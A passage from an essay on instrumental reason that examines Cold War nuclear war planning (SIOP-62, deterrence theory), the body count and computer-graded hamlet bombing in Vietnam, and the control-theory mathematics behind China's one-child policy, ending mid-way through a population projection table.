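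The quotation is famous but weakly sourced. Blair named nobody who had heard the remark and cited no document, and he published it seven years later, after von Neumann had died. Later writers often cite each other for it. But Blair's obituary was admiring, he had evidently talked to von Neumann's wife and colleagues, and at his 1955 Senate confirmation hearing von Neumann described himself as violently opposed to Marxism. Von Neumann probably favoured preventive war around 1950, but his exact words are uncertain.

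It is even less clear that game theory led him to this view. Blair describes the theory of games elsewhere in the obituary, but not where he explains von Neumann's case for preventive war. There he reports that von Neumann thought a world government was inevitable, that it could not come while Communism ruled half the globe, and that war with the Russians was a question of when, not whether. The argument needs only one line of arithmetic. If a war now would cost C₁, and a later war against a better-armed enemy would cost C₂, attacking now is cheaper when

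p × C₂ > C₁

where p is the chance of a later war. If the later war would be five times as costly, attacking pays once p exceeds 20%. Von Neumann set p at 1, and then any increase in cost is enough. More than seventy-five years have passed without that war, so his confidence looks badly mistaken. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who used no game theory, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war while only the West had the bomb.

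The US government considered preventive war and rejected it. NSC-68, the main policy paper of April 1950, gave practical reasons, such as doubt that an attack would defeat the Soviet Union, but also noted that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. Officials knew the argument for attacking first, and a moral constraint was one reason they did not act on it.

### The war plan of 1961

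The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961 and was the first war plan to combine all American nuclear forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explained it to President Kennedy that September in *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). Planners cut a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations and covered these with 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. About 800 of the aiming points were military. The forces on permanent alert carried 1,685 weapons, and with enough warning the full force would carry 3,267.

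The plan had fourteen options, but they differed mainly in how many hours the forces had to prepare. The president could spare targets in Eastern Europe, except air defences. He could also order the forces to spare cities, though the Joint Chiefs warned of "grave risks" because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". China would be hit along with the Soviet Union even if it had nothing to do with the war.

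The briefing repeatedly uses the word "optimum", but planners tried to maximise the chance of destroying each target. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that they wanted 95% assurance against targets that directly threatened the United States. If each weapon has a 60% chance of arriving, n weapons give a chance of 1 − 0.4ⁿ that at least one does. Two weapons give 84%, three give just under 94% and four give 97%. Raising the standard from 75% to 95% therefore doubles the number of weapons from two to four and, on average, the number that explode. Under rules of this kind, a city the size of Nagasaki would have received three bombs, each about four times as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945.

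Counting every death as a harm would have limited the planned killing, but SIOP-62 counted additional deaths as a harm only if the victims were friendly. Under the policy behind the plan, the planners had to protect allies and be careful in Eastern Europe, whose people they assumed were not responsible for their governments. Nobody applied the same reasoning to Soviet and Chinese citizens, who had no more control over their governments.

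### How many people the plan would have killed

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a RAND analyst working for the defence department. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls drafting a question in the spring of 1961 that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in Kennedy's name. He asked how many people in the Soviet Union and China would die if their plan for nuclear war were carried out. Air Force planners had told him that nobody had worked this out, and he hoped to embarrass the Joint Chiefs into changing the plan. They answered within about a week, and gave figures for other countries in response to a follow-up question.

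| Estimate | Where | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Chiefs' report, June 1961 | Soviet Union | 108 million |
| | China | 104 million |
| Ellsberg's recollection | Soviet Union and China, at once | 275 million |
| | The same, after six months | 325 million |
| | Eastern Europe | about 100 million |
| | Western Europe, depending on the wind | up to 100 million |
| | Neutral and other neighbouring countries | at least 100 million |

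Ellsberg put total deaths at roughly 600 million. Burr (2023), a historian who has spent decades getting such documents declassified, notes that nobody has found the paper Ellsberg saw, and contrasts his total with the 212 million in the surviving report. But Ellsberg's total includes many more countries. His figure for the Soviet Union and China alone, the two countries covered by the 212 million, is 275 to 325 million, and some of the remaining difference could come from counting slow deaths from fallout.

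Ellsberg's figure for Eastern Europe is harder to accept, because it implies that almost all of the about 100 million people living in the Soviet Union's European satellites in 1961 would die. The surviving report's estimate for Poland was 2.6 million casualties, less than a tenth of the population. But both sets of figures leave out deaths from fire, which Ellsberg thought might have doubled the toll. On any reading of the evidence, the planners expected to kill hundreds of millions of people.

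They did not expect this to keep Americans safe. The June report estimated that even if the United States struck first, only 42% of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces would suffer severe damage. Burr also describes a secret 1958 government study in which a war kills 50 million Americans and 196 million people in the communist countries. The study still concluded that the balance of strength would favour the United States.

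### Who wrote it, and who objected

General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, directed the joint military staff that wrote SIOP-62 at his headquarters in Nebraska. The civilian game theorists did not write it, and several tried to get rid of it. Ellsberg had already drafted guidance for changing it when he asked his question. In Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Power listens to the RAND analyst William Kaufmann explain a strategy that would spare Soviet cities, and asks why Kaufmann is so concerned with saving Russian lives. If that is how Power thought, he gave those lives no weight, or even counted their loss as a benefit.

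Senior officers objected too. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004), Navy and Army leaders feared that fallout from so many weapons would endanger American forces, and the head of the Marine Corps complained that the plan treated all communist countries alike, including any that stayed out of the war. President Eisenhower reportedly said the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he approved it. Ellsberg believed Eisenhower wanted a single plan largely to save money.

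SIOP-62 therefore can't be blamed on game theory. But the plan is still good evidence for the broader charge against instrumental reason, because Power's staff did what Horkheimer described. They efficiently pursued an objective set by their superiors, and it was not their job to ask whether that objective was worth several hundred million lives.

The civilians' alternative was also dangerous. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memo by the economist and White House aide Carl Kaysen, criticised SIOP-62 as essentially a plan for responding to an attack, which might not suit the Berlin crisis. According to the National Security Archive, Kaysen wanted to plan for a small nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union's few intercontinental missiles. He expected it to kill far fewer people than SIOP-62 would, and hoped that Soviet leaders would then spare American cities.

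A less destructive plan is also easier to use. Suppose a president would order the full attack in one crisis out of a hundred, and the limited attack in ten. If half of the limited attacks escalated to full-scale war, the limited plan would cause five such wars for every one under the old plan. Nobody knows the real numbers, which is why strategists who all wanted fewer deaths could disagree so completely about limited nuclear war. President Nixon ordered smaller options in 1974, but according to Burr, the options planners produced still required large numbers of weapons into the 1980s.

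### The critics of nuclear strategy

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist, was unusual among the critics because he was an expert on game theory. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that strategists were using numbers they had no basis for. The 1% limit in the chicken example comes from valuing the disaster at −1,000. If the value is −100,000, a government should stand firm only when the chance of meeting a firm opponent is below 0.01%, and no experiment can show which value is right. Nor can anyone estimate the probability of a nuclear war from past frequencies. Rapoport also thought that people who learn to see a conflict as a game stop asking whether they should take part in it.

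Philip Green, a political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that experts on deterrence had presented political judgements as scientific findings. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, a 1964 article in the magazine *Dissent*, argues that a strategy of deterrence serves only some of the values Americans hold. A strategist who begins from deterrence has already chosen among those values, and his mathematics can hide that choice from his readers and perhaps from himself.

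Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2016) takes the argument furthest. She argues that once strategists saw the world as a prisoner's dilemma, they could no longer defend a policy of pure deterrence. A player in that game has no reason to keep a promise or refrain from harm when he would gain by doing otherwise, so he should seek the ability to fight and win. In her account, this reasoning helped move American policy towards plans for fighting a nuclear war.

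The timing is a problem for this explanation. Most of the aiming points in SIOP-62 were already military, and generals had wanted to destroy Soviet forces since the 1940s, independently of game theory. Amadae's argument better explains why civilian strategists later found it hard to resist such plans.

In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), the historian Paul Erickson and five co-authors describe how researchers across American social science hoped during the Cold War to replace judgement with rules so exact that a machine could follow them, partly because they didn't trust leaders to think clearly in a crisis. SIOP-62 was similarly rigid, but because thousands of weapons were difficult to coordinate at short notice. The analysts who knew most about formal rules asked for a plan with more choices.

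### The case for the strategists

Defenders of the strategists usually begin with Albert Wohlstetter, who led a RAND study in the early 1950s on where to base American bombers. The Air Force planned to use overseas bases close to the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter's team asked how many bombers would survive a surprise attack, and concluded that it would be safer and cheaper to keep the bombers in the United States and use the foreign bases mainly for refuelling. A force of 300 bombers that would have 150 left after an attack is a stronger deterrent than a force of 1,000 that would have 100 left.

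Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up in a war that neither wanted because each feared that the other was afraid. Suppose a country would lose 100 if it were attacked first, but only 40 if it attacked first, because it would destroy most of the enemy's weapons. Its leaders should attack if they think the chance of an enemy attack is above 40%. The enemy's leaders know this, which gives them a reason to attack sooner, and so on. If both sides had forces that could survive a first strike, the country might lose 95 by attacking first. Its leaders should then wait unless they are at least 95% sure that an attack is coming.

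Neither player in this example cares about the other side's people, yet the analysis supports choosing weapons that make war less likely. This is the clearest evidence against the strong claim in the nuclear case. Robert McNamara, by then defence secretary, used a similar argument in 1962 to reject an Air Force proposal for a force able to win by striking first. He told Kennedy that about 100 Soviet missiles would survive a first strike and could kill roughly 50 million Americans.

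The strategists also gave governments reasons to negotiate. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections that expose cheating early reduce the gain from building in secret. If they lower the 4 in the table to below 3, each country does best to show restraint when the other does. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences followed the same logic as the basing study, because a country that can't stop a counter-attack has less reason to strike first.

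A secure retaliatory force protects each country by putting the other's civilians permanently at risk, and McNamara's department judged whether its forces were adequate partly by the share of the Soviet population they could kill. Anyone who believes it is wrong to threaten innocent people with death must reject the policy even if it works. Wohlstetter's analysis could also go wrong if its facts were wrong. In the late 1950s many Americans, including RAND analysts, believed the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in long-range missiles, but it turned out to have only a handful.

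### What follows from the absence of nuclear war

A long peace can easily occur even if there is a small risk of nuclear war each year, though defenders point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war is r each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. From the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 to 2026, n is 77.

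| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of no war in 77 years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |

The absence of a nuclear war so far is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5% or more, which would have given at most a 2% chance of reaching 2026 without one. It is much weaker evidence about lower risks. Someone who started out thinking that 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only two to one, even though a war in the next century would be unlikely at 0.1% a year and more likely than not at 1%. Nor does the absence of war prove that deterrence kept the peace, since the American and Soviet governments may not have wanted another war anyway after the losses of the Second World War.

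Near misses reveal more about the risk of nuclear war than the number of peaceful years does. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Some of the crew later said the captain wanted to get the torpedo ready and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down, though accounts differ. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training exercise into the American warning system, and fighters took off before radar and satellite operators confirmed that no missiles were coming. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger.

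False alarms were especially dangerous because both sides had plans to strike first if they believed the other was about to, as the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* explains. Ellsberg discovered another danger in the Pacific. Eisenhower had secretly allowed regional commanders to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington, and the admiral in Hawaii had passed the authority further down. Radio contact failed about once a day on each stage of the route from Washington.

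These few successes don't show that the safeguards were reliable, even though somebody checked and waited every time. If there were five alarms this serious, and each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the world still had a 59% chance of getting through all five without one. Officers may have been careful because they knew what a mistake could do, and defenders of deterrence can fairly credit it with that care.

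### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He wants an agreement that includes China, but no negotiations are under way.

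On 19 November 2026 Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of its kind. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and announced no talks on arms reductions. China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) cites as one hopeful sign that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts first.

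The problem is harder with a third nuclear power than in the two-player table. If American planners want as many weapons as Russia and China have together, and Russia and China each want as many as the United States, all three can meet their goals only if none of them has any weapons.

The Pentagon is also returning to the argument over limited war. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, its head of policy, said he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional conflicts where American survival is not at stake. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the new guidance will put more emphasis on short-range weapons. The guidance may also relax the requirement to be able to destroy enemy nuclear forces, which has long driven the size of the American arsenal. The United States might then build fewer long-range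 weapons but be more willing to use a short-range one first.

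## Measurement and bombing in the Vietnam War

Robert McNamara, who had studied the B-29 raids on Japan as a young officer, was US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968 and used statistics to run much of the Vietnam War. He believed that anyone who sets an objective must keep measuring whether the plan is achieving it. In Vietnam, some of McNamara's own analysts learned from such measurements that the strategy was failing. Defenders of calculation can argue that measurement protects people by revealing such failures, but in this case the strategy continued, and some of the measurements probably made the killing worse.

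The war began as an insurgency in South Vietnam by communist guerrillas, whom Americans called the Viet Cong. Communist North Vietnam supported them. President Lyndon Johnson sent about 200,000 American troops in 1965, and the number peaked at more than half a million. The troops left in 1973, and the North won two years later. The Vietnamese government has estimated that more than 3 million people died between 1954 and 1975, over 2 million of them civilians. All sides killed civilians, and estimates of each side's share vary widely.

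### The body count

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, planned to win by attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Planners called the point when losses would overtake replacements the crossover point. There was no front line to track, so the army counted enemy dead to judge how close it was to that point. The body count was a proxy measure, a number that people track because the thing that matters is hard to measure. The army also tracked the ratio of enemy to American deaths and the ammunition it fired, while the air force counted flights and tons of bombs.

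McNamara still defended the body count in *In Retrospect*, his 1995 memoir with VanDeMark. He argued that "things you can count, you ought to count," and that deaths are one such thing in a war of attrition. This defence is weak because soldiers often could not tell fighters from farmers, so they did not count only dead fighters. Once superiors judged commanders by the count, a commander could also improve his record by exaggerating or by reporting dead civilians as enemy soldiers, both of which were easier than fighting better.

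Suppose a helicopter crew sees ten people running across a field, three of them guerrillas. If the crew kills all ten, its unit reports ten enemy dead, but the Viet Cong have lost only three fighters. If every two civilian deaths lead one angry relative to join the guerrillas, the seven dead civilians bring in three or four recruits, leaving the Viet Cong no weaker. A commander should therefore tell the crew to hold its fire if his superiors judge him by enemy strength, but to shoot if they judge him by the body count.

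The rules of engagement gave commanders a lot of freedom. The economists Dell and Querubin (2017) explain in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* that troops could attack a village without warning if shots came from its direction, and in "free-fire zones" they could shoot anyone. South Vietnamese officials were supposed to warn people to leave these zones, but American investigators doubted that the warnings worked. In a survey of generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam, only 19% said that soldiers had carefully followed the rules before the public learned of the My Lai massacre in November 1969. In 1970 the army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that the body count encouraged violations.

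This is good evidence that the incentive existed, but nobody knows how many civilians died because of it. Contempt for the victims may also have played a part. Westmoreland told a documentary film-maker that "life is cheap in the Orient". A commander who believes this gives civilian deaths little weight, regardless of how his superiors measure success.

The same incentive distorted reports from the field. Ellsberg described a district adviser who kept reporting that the Viet Cong still held hamlets in his area. The adviser's division commander complained, "Son, you're writing our own report card in this country." The political philosopher Hannah Arendt quoted the remark in The New York Review of Books.

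### Bombing the North in steps

The United States began bombing North Vietnam in March 1965 and gradually intensified the bombing over the next three years. The theory behind this resembled Schelling's work on threats, in that only the prospect of further damage gives an enemy a reason to give way, so the bomber should destroy a little and leave the enemy with something to lose. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, argued that reprisals would make anyone considering guerrilla war in future expect greater losses.

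To use the threat of further bombing, planners must know how much the enemy wants to win. Suppose the North's leaders value control of the South at 100 and think they have an even chance of getting it. Fighting on is worth 50 to them, so they should stop only if they expect the harm from further bombing to exceed 50. American planners who think the leaders value control at only 40 will expect them to stop when that harm exceeds 20. When bombing at that level fails, the planners can't tell whether slightly more would work or no amount would.

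Schelling himself was doubtful about the bombing. According to Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, McNamara's aide John McNaughton, a friend of Schelling's, asked him what the bombing should make North Vietnam do. The two men could not think of anything that the North could visibly do and would not simply undo afterwards. Schelling thought the bombing should last no more than a few weeks, because if it had not worked by then, it never would.

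Officials had other reasons to expect failure. American intelligence estimated in 1961 that 80 to 90% of the Viet Cong were local recruits, so they might fight on even if the North gave up. In January 1966 McNamara and the Joint Chiefs calculated that an enlarged communist force would need only 140 tons of supplies a day from the North. That was no more than 70% of what the supply trail could carry, so bombing would have to destroy at least 30% of the trail's capacity before the force ran short. Walt Rostow, an economist who succeeded Bundy, had argued that the North's leader, Ho Chi Minh, now had an "industrial complex to protect", but the country had little industry to bomb.

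Some officials had aims that the bombing could serve even if the North never gave way. Bundy told Johnson that the policy would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would answer the charge that the government had not done all it could. In 1965 McNaughton weighted American aims as 70% to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20% to keep the territory from China, and 10% to give the people of South Vietnam a better and freer life.

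Many military officers blamed the failure on gradual escalation, which gave the North time to build air defences and disperse its supplies. A sudden attack would probably have done more damage, but it would not have dealt with the locally recruited guerrillas.

### How a computer graded hamlets

The United States dropped about four times as many tons of bombs on South Vietnam, its ally, as on the North. From 1970, computer-generated security scores for hamlets influenced where some of the bombs fell. McNamara's Pentagon had started the scoring system in 1967, with American advisers grading hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) by their own impressions. Two studies found that these grades did not always match conditions, so the government hired a consulting firm to design a formula. Advisers then answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and a mainframe computer in Saigon or Washington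 processed the answers.

The formula sorted most of the questions into nineteen groups and used Bayes's rule, which revises probabilities in the light of new evidence. Suppose a group has one question, whether armed guerrillas entered the hamlet that month, and the chance of the answer "no" is 90% in an A hamlet, 70% in a B, 50% in a C, 30% in a D and 10% in an E. All five grades start out equally likely. After a "no", their probabilities are 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. An A is worth five points, a B four, and so on, which makes the group's score

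5 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.28 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.04 = 3.8

The computer rounded this to 4, a B. It then combined the nineteen rounded scores into one overall grade, which was the only result that reached military planners.

The figures were less objective than they looked. The designers got the probabilities for one group of questions by surveying officers, whom they told at the start that they would help design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

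### Similar hamlets, different bombing

Dell and Querubin realised that the rounding had created something close to an experiment, because planners could see different grades for hamlets with practically the same security. In a simplified example with only two groups of questions, two hamlets both score 4.7 on the first group, which rounds to 5. On the second, one scores 4.50, which rounds to 5, and the other scores 4.49, which rounds to 4. The first hamlet gets an A. The second averages 4.5, which the formula rounds down at this stage, so it gets a B.

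Over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence, and commanders planned most of them in advance to fill a quota. They considered each hamlet's grade along with troop positions and enemy movements. Dell and Querubin rebuilt the unrounded scores from computer tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM, and compared hamlets on either side of each cutoff between grades.

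| Line between grades | Chance of a strike in a given month, just above | Just below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | about 5% | 10% |
| B and C | about 25% | 30% |
| C and D | about 50% | about 50% |
| D and E | about 55% | nearly 75% |

Before they were graded, hamlets just above and just below the lines had suffered strikes equally often. In 1969 the computer calculated grades that nobody sent to planners, and those grades had no effect on later bombing. Ground troops and aid teams also went equally often to hamlets on both sides of a line. Any later difference between the hamlets therefore probably came from the bombing.

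Across all four lines, the share of the war's remaining months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line than for those just above. The estimates imply that the hamlets just below were also about 4.5 points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad, or roughly one point for each extra point of bombing. Strikes hit the average hamlet in 26% of months, so average bombing, compared with none, raised the chance of a guerrilla squad by about 27 points.

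| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, compared with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Village has a guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack the hamlet in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All village committee posts are filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Children have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
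| People take part in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The squads consisted of local people, so guerrillas had not simply moved in from elsewhere. Anger seems a better explanation than lost income, because the economic effects were weaker and came later. Bombing also lowered a hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size, since the 95% range for the guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points. The results apply only to hamlets where the grade affected the decision to bomb, because planners with detailed intelligence about a target would have bombed it whatever its grade. The results may not hold in other wars. Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling in Chechnya, where drunken soldiers often fired at random, reduced insurgent attacks from the villages it hit.

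Still, the planners used the score to guide bombing, though a low grade meant only that a hamlet was insecure and was no evidence that bombing would make it safer. The Pentagon had the data to check whether bombing improved security and apparently never did. Robert Komer, who had directed the agency that collected the data, wrote in 1970 that its "full exploitation may have to be left to the academic community".

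### Army and Marine districts

Until 1970 the US Marines commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army commanded the region just south of it. The Army relied on large sweeps and heavy firepower. The Marines placed small units in villages, worked with local police and paid for schools and clinics. They also kept statistics, but mainly to track this work.

Dell and Querubin compared 302 observations of hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. Hamlets on the Marine side were 56 percentage points less likely to have armed Viet Cong present and 48 points less likely to be attacked. They also had better schooling and health care. The Viet Cong's political organisation was equally active on both sides. In surveys covering a wider area, people in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans.

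The two regions may have differed in ways other than tactics. Viet Cong attacks before the Marines arrived were similar on both sides, as were the test scores of Army and Marine recruits, but the Marine side had more roads, and Marine officers could spend longer in combat posts. When the Army took over some Marine districts in 1967, it fired far more shells, 88% of them at no specific target, and people became refugees five times as fast, which supports the explanation based on tactics. This evidence does not show that the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

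### The analysts' case against attrition

McNamara's systems analysts used economics and statistics to compare military policies. Their director, Alain Enthoven, came from RAND. In May 1967 they circulated a paper arguing that attrition could not work as Westmoreland intended. Thayer (1975) reprinted the paper in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*.

The analysts classified 56 firefights from 1966 by how each began. In 37, the enemy had ambushed or attacked the Americans, and in seven more the Americans had run into hidden, fortified positions. The analysts also went through reports on 77 operations, but they could classify only 38% of the enemy losses this way because the rest of the body count had no clear explanation. Of the losses they could classify, 62% came in fights that the enemy had sought.

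An enemy who chooses when to fight can also control how many men he loses. Suppose he can bring in 6,000 new soldiers a month and loses 300 in each large battle. If he fights 25 battles in a month, he loses 7,500 men and passes the crossover point, so his army shrinks. He can then cut back to 15 battles a month and lose only 4,500 men, so his army grows again, however many patrols the Americans send out.

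A second paper, in September 1968, used monthly figures for the previous two and a half years. Enemy deaths rose and fell with the number of enemy attacks (a correlation of 0.91), and American deaths followed the number of attacks even more closely. Enemy deaths had almost no relationship to the number of large allied operations. The analysts called attrition "untenable" if the enemy could keep controlling its losses by choosing how often to attack, and estimated that the enemy could sustain its recent losses for at least three more years.

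The Army staff objected that the analysts had compared unlike things, since one large operation might include a dozen fights but counted only once. The staff also denied that an enemy who mostly avoids battle has the initiative. The first objection is reasonable, and heavy fighting would produce more deaths on both sides no matter who started it. But the analysts answered the second well by pointing out that the guerrillas did not have to win battles if they could hold out until the Americans went home.

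About 350 copies of the analysts' report went out each month, including to the White House, the State Department and commanders in Saigon, and 52 of 55 readers who answered a questionnaire called it useful. Yet in the spring of 1967 Westmoreland concluded that he had reached the crossover point. The CIA disagreed, and McNamara and VanDeMark later conceded that the CIA was right and that the enemy had largely controlled its own casualties.

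The analysts objected that attrition would fail, much as Tizard had objected to Cherwell's bombing estimate. In their papers on attrition, they counted American and enemy dead but not dead villagers. If the enemy had been unable to avoid battle, the analysts' argument would have given Westmoreland no reason to stop.

### Arendt and the problem-solvers

Arendt made the best-known philosophical charge against these officials in *Lying in Politics*, her 1971 essay on the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of the war. She wrote that the "problem-solvers" from universities and think tanks "did not judge, they calculated", and that by translating everything into numbers they lost sight of the misery their solutions caused.

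Arendt gives the example of officials putting percentages on risks. An official might call an action acceptable because it would probably not cause a general war, but she thought that even an 80 percent chance of avoiding one could not justify the action, given how terrible such a war would be. She is right about the decision, but a proper calculation also rejects the action. If success has a value of 10 and a general war has a value of −1,000, the action is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192. An official who looks only at the odds ignores how much worse a war would be than success would be good. Arendt could reply that the harm of such a war is incalculable, as Rapoport said of the numbers in nuclear strategy.

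Her essay is more careful than its most famous line. She blamed the disaster primarily on the Cold War ideology of an older generation and denied that the problem-solvers' methods were its root. She also stressed that the intelligence services had reported accurately for years and that decision-makers ignored them. The government bombed the North against the advice of McNamara's systems analysts. She thought the aim was to preserve an image of American power, and that officials who cared mainly about an image had little use for facts about Vietnam.

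The analysts' papers support this part of her essay better than they support her charge against calculation. She grouped together people who behaved quite differently. Bundy and Rostow reasoned from general theories about deterrence and economic development, whereas the systems analysts compared a strategy with its results and reported that it was failing.

### What McNamara knew

McNamara judged the war unwinnable in late 1965, long before he left office, but kept citing misleading statistics in public to show that it was going well, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *McNamara at War*, a 2025 biography by the journalist Philip Taubman and his brother William, a political scientist. The biography draws on new sources, including a secret diary kept by McNamara's top Vietnam aide, according to William Taubman Books. By the order test, the statistics he cited in public were justifications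 for a policy that he no longer believed could succeed.

In January 1966, after reaching that judgement, McNamara recommended roughly doubling the number of troops to 368,000. *Decisions Indecisions Visions and Revisions*, a study of his Vietnam policy, explains that he had little faith in a military victory but expected negotiations to begin soon. He was willing to let people die to improve a bargaining position, and the negotiations did not begin as soon as he expected. In October he told Johnson in a secret memo, *Actions Recommended for Vietnam, October 14, 1966*, that he saw "no reasonable way" to end the war soon.

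Politics also limited what McNamara's analysis could achieve. In 1965 he wanted to call up the reserves, which would have made the scale of the war obvious to the public. Johnson refused but sent the troops anyway, as The VVA Veteran recounts. Kirkus Reviews (2025) notes McNamara's loyalty to Johnson and his despair that he had failed to push for withdrawal.

In the conflict test, then, leaders mostly acted on the fear of losing rather than on the calculation. The strong claim is therefore a poor explanation of why the war continued. The fanaticism explanation doesn't quite fit either, since Johnson and many of his advisers worried about elections and reputation as well as communism. The strong claim better explains conduct lower in the chain of command, where an officer with no hatred of villagers could earn a good record by counting dead villagers as enemy dead.

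In May 1967 McNamara did take civilian casualties into account. He wrote to Johnson that the sight of a superpower killing or seriously injuring a thousand non-combatants a week was "not a pretty one", and he opposed Westmoreland's request for up to 200,000 more troops. Osnos's *McNamara in 67* quotes McNamara's recollection that the response from Rostow and others was "dangerously strong". Johnson approved a much smaller increase that summer, and in November he announced that McNamara would leave to run the World Bank.

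## China's one-child policy and the mathematics behind it

From 1980 to 2015 the Chinese government limited most families to one child, or to two in much of the countryside if the first was a girl. Song Jian, an engineer who worked on missile guidance, supplied mathematics that officials used to justify the limit. He started from a target population for China in a hundred years and calculated how many children women should have to reach it, whereas the systems analysts in Washington had measured the results of a war that other people had chosen to fight. Nobody involved hated the families affected, so the case might support the strong claim.

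### Steering a population

Sociology and demography had almost disappeared from China under Mao, but most defence scientists could keep working. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes Song as a Soviet-trained specialist in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, and a protégé of Mao's trusted science adviser. When the new leadership wanted advice on population in the late 1970s, he had computers, political connections and prestige that social scientists lacked.

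In 1978 Song attended an engineering congress in Helsinki, where he learned of European work that applied control theory to population. He also drew on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used a computer model to warn that growth would exhaust the earth's resources. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that Song modified this work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only way out. She had already traced the policy's core ideas to Western science in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), disputing the common American view that communism alone explained the policy.

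Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. A missile engineer knows the missile's position and speed, and looks for the engine settings that will bring it closest to where it should land. In the population version, the number of people of each age takes the place of the missile's position. Each year the survivors grow a year older, and the number of births is

births in year t = b(t) × Σ h(a) × W(a, t)

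where W(a, t) is the number of women aged a, h(a) is the share of her children that a woman has at that age, and b(t) is the average number of children per woman. The planner takes the ages and death rates as given and chooses b for each year so that the total population ends up near the target.

Song's group put China's ideal population in about 2080 at 650 to 700 million, when the country already had nearly a billion people. They recommended cutting fertility to one child per woman by 1985, holding it there for 20 to 40 years, and then slowly raising it to about two. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that the formulas were identical to those for missiles and only the inputs changed. An engineer can set a missile's thrust directly, but b(t) depends on what hundreds of millions of couples do, and the equation doesn't include what officials would have to do to couples who wanted a second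 child.

### A projection by hand

Suppose a country has 550 million people under 25, 280 million aged 25 to 49 and 150 million aged 50 or over, roughly as China did in 1980. Every 25 years, the oldest group dies, the other two move up one step, and the children of the former youngest group take its place. The total fertility rate is the number of children the average woman would have at current birth rates. A rate of 2.2 is a realistic estimate of what would have kept China's population stable in 1980. This is higher than the 2.1 Scientific American gives because more children died young. At a rate of 3, each generation is 3/2.2 = 1.36 times as large as the one before, so 550 million young people have 750 million children.

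| Children per woman | 1980 | 2005 | 2030 | 2055 | 2080 | Aged 50 or over in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 throughout | 980 | 1,580 | 2,320 | 3,170 | 4,320 | 24% |
| 2 throughout | 980 | 1,330 | 1,500 | 1,370 | 1,240 | 37% |
| 1 throughout | 980 | 1,080 | 910 | 420 | 190 | 60% |
| 1 until 2005, then 2.2 | 980 | 1,080 | 1,050 | 750 | 750 | 52% |

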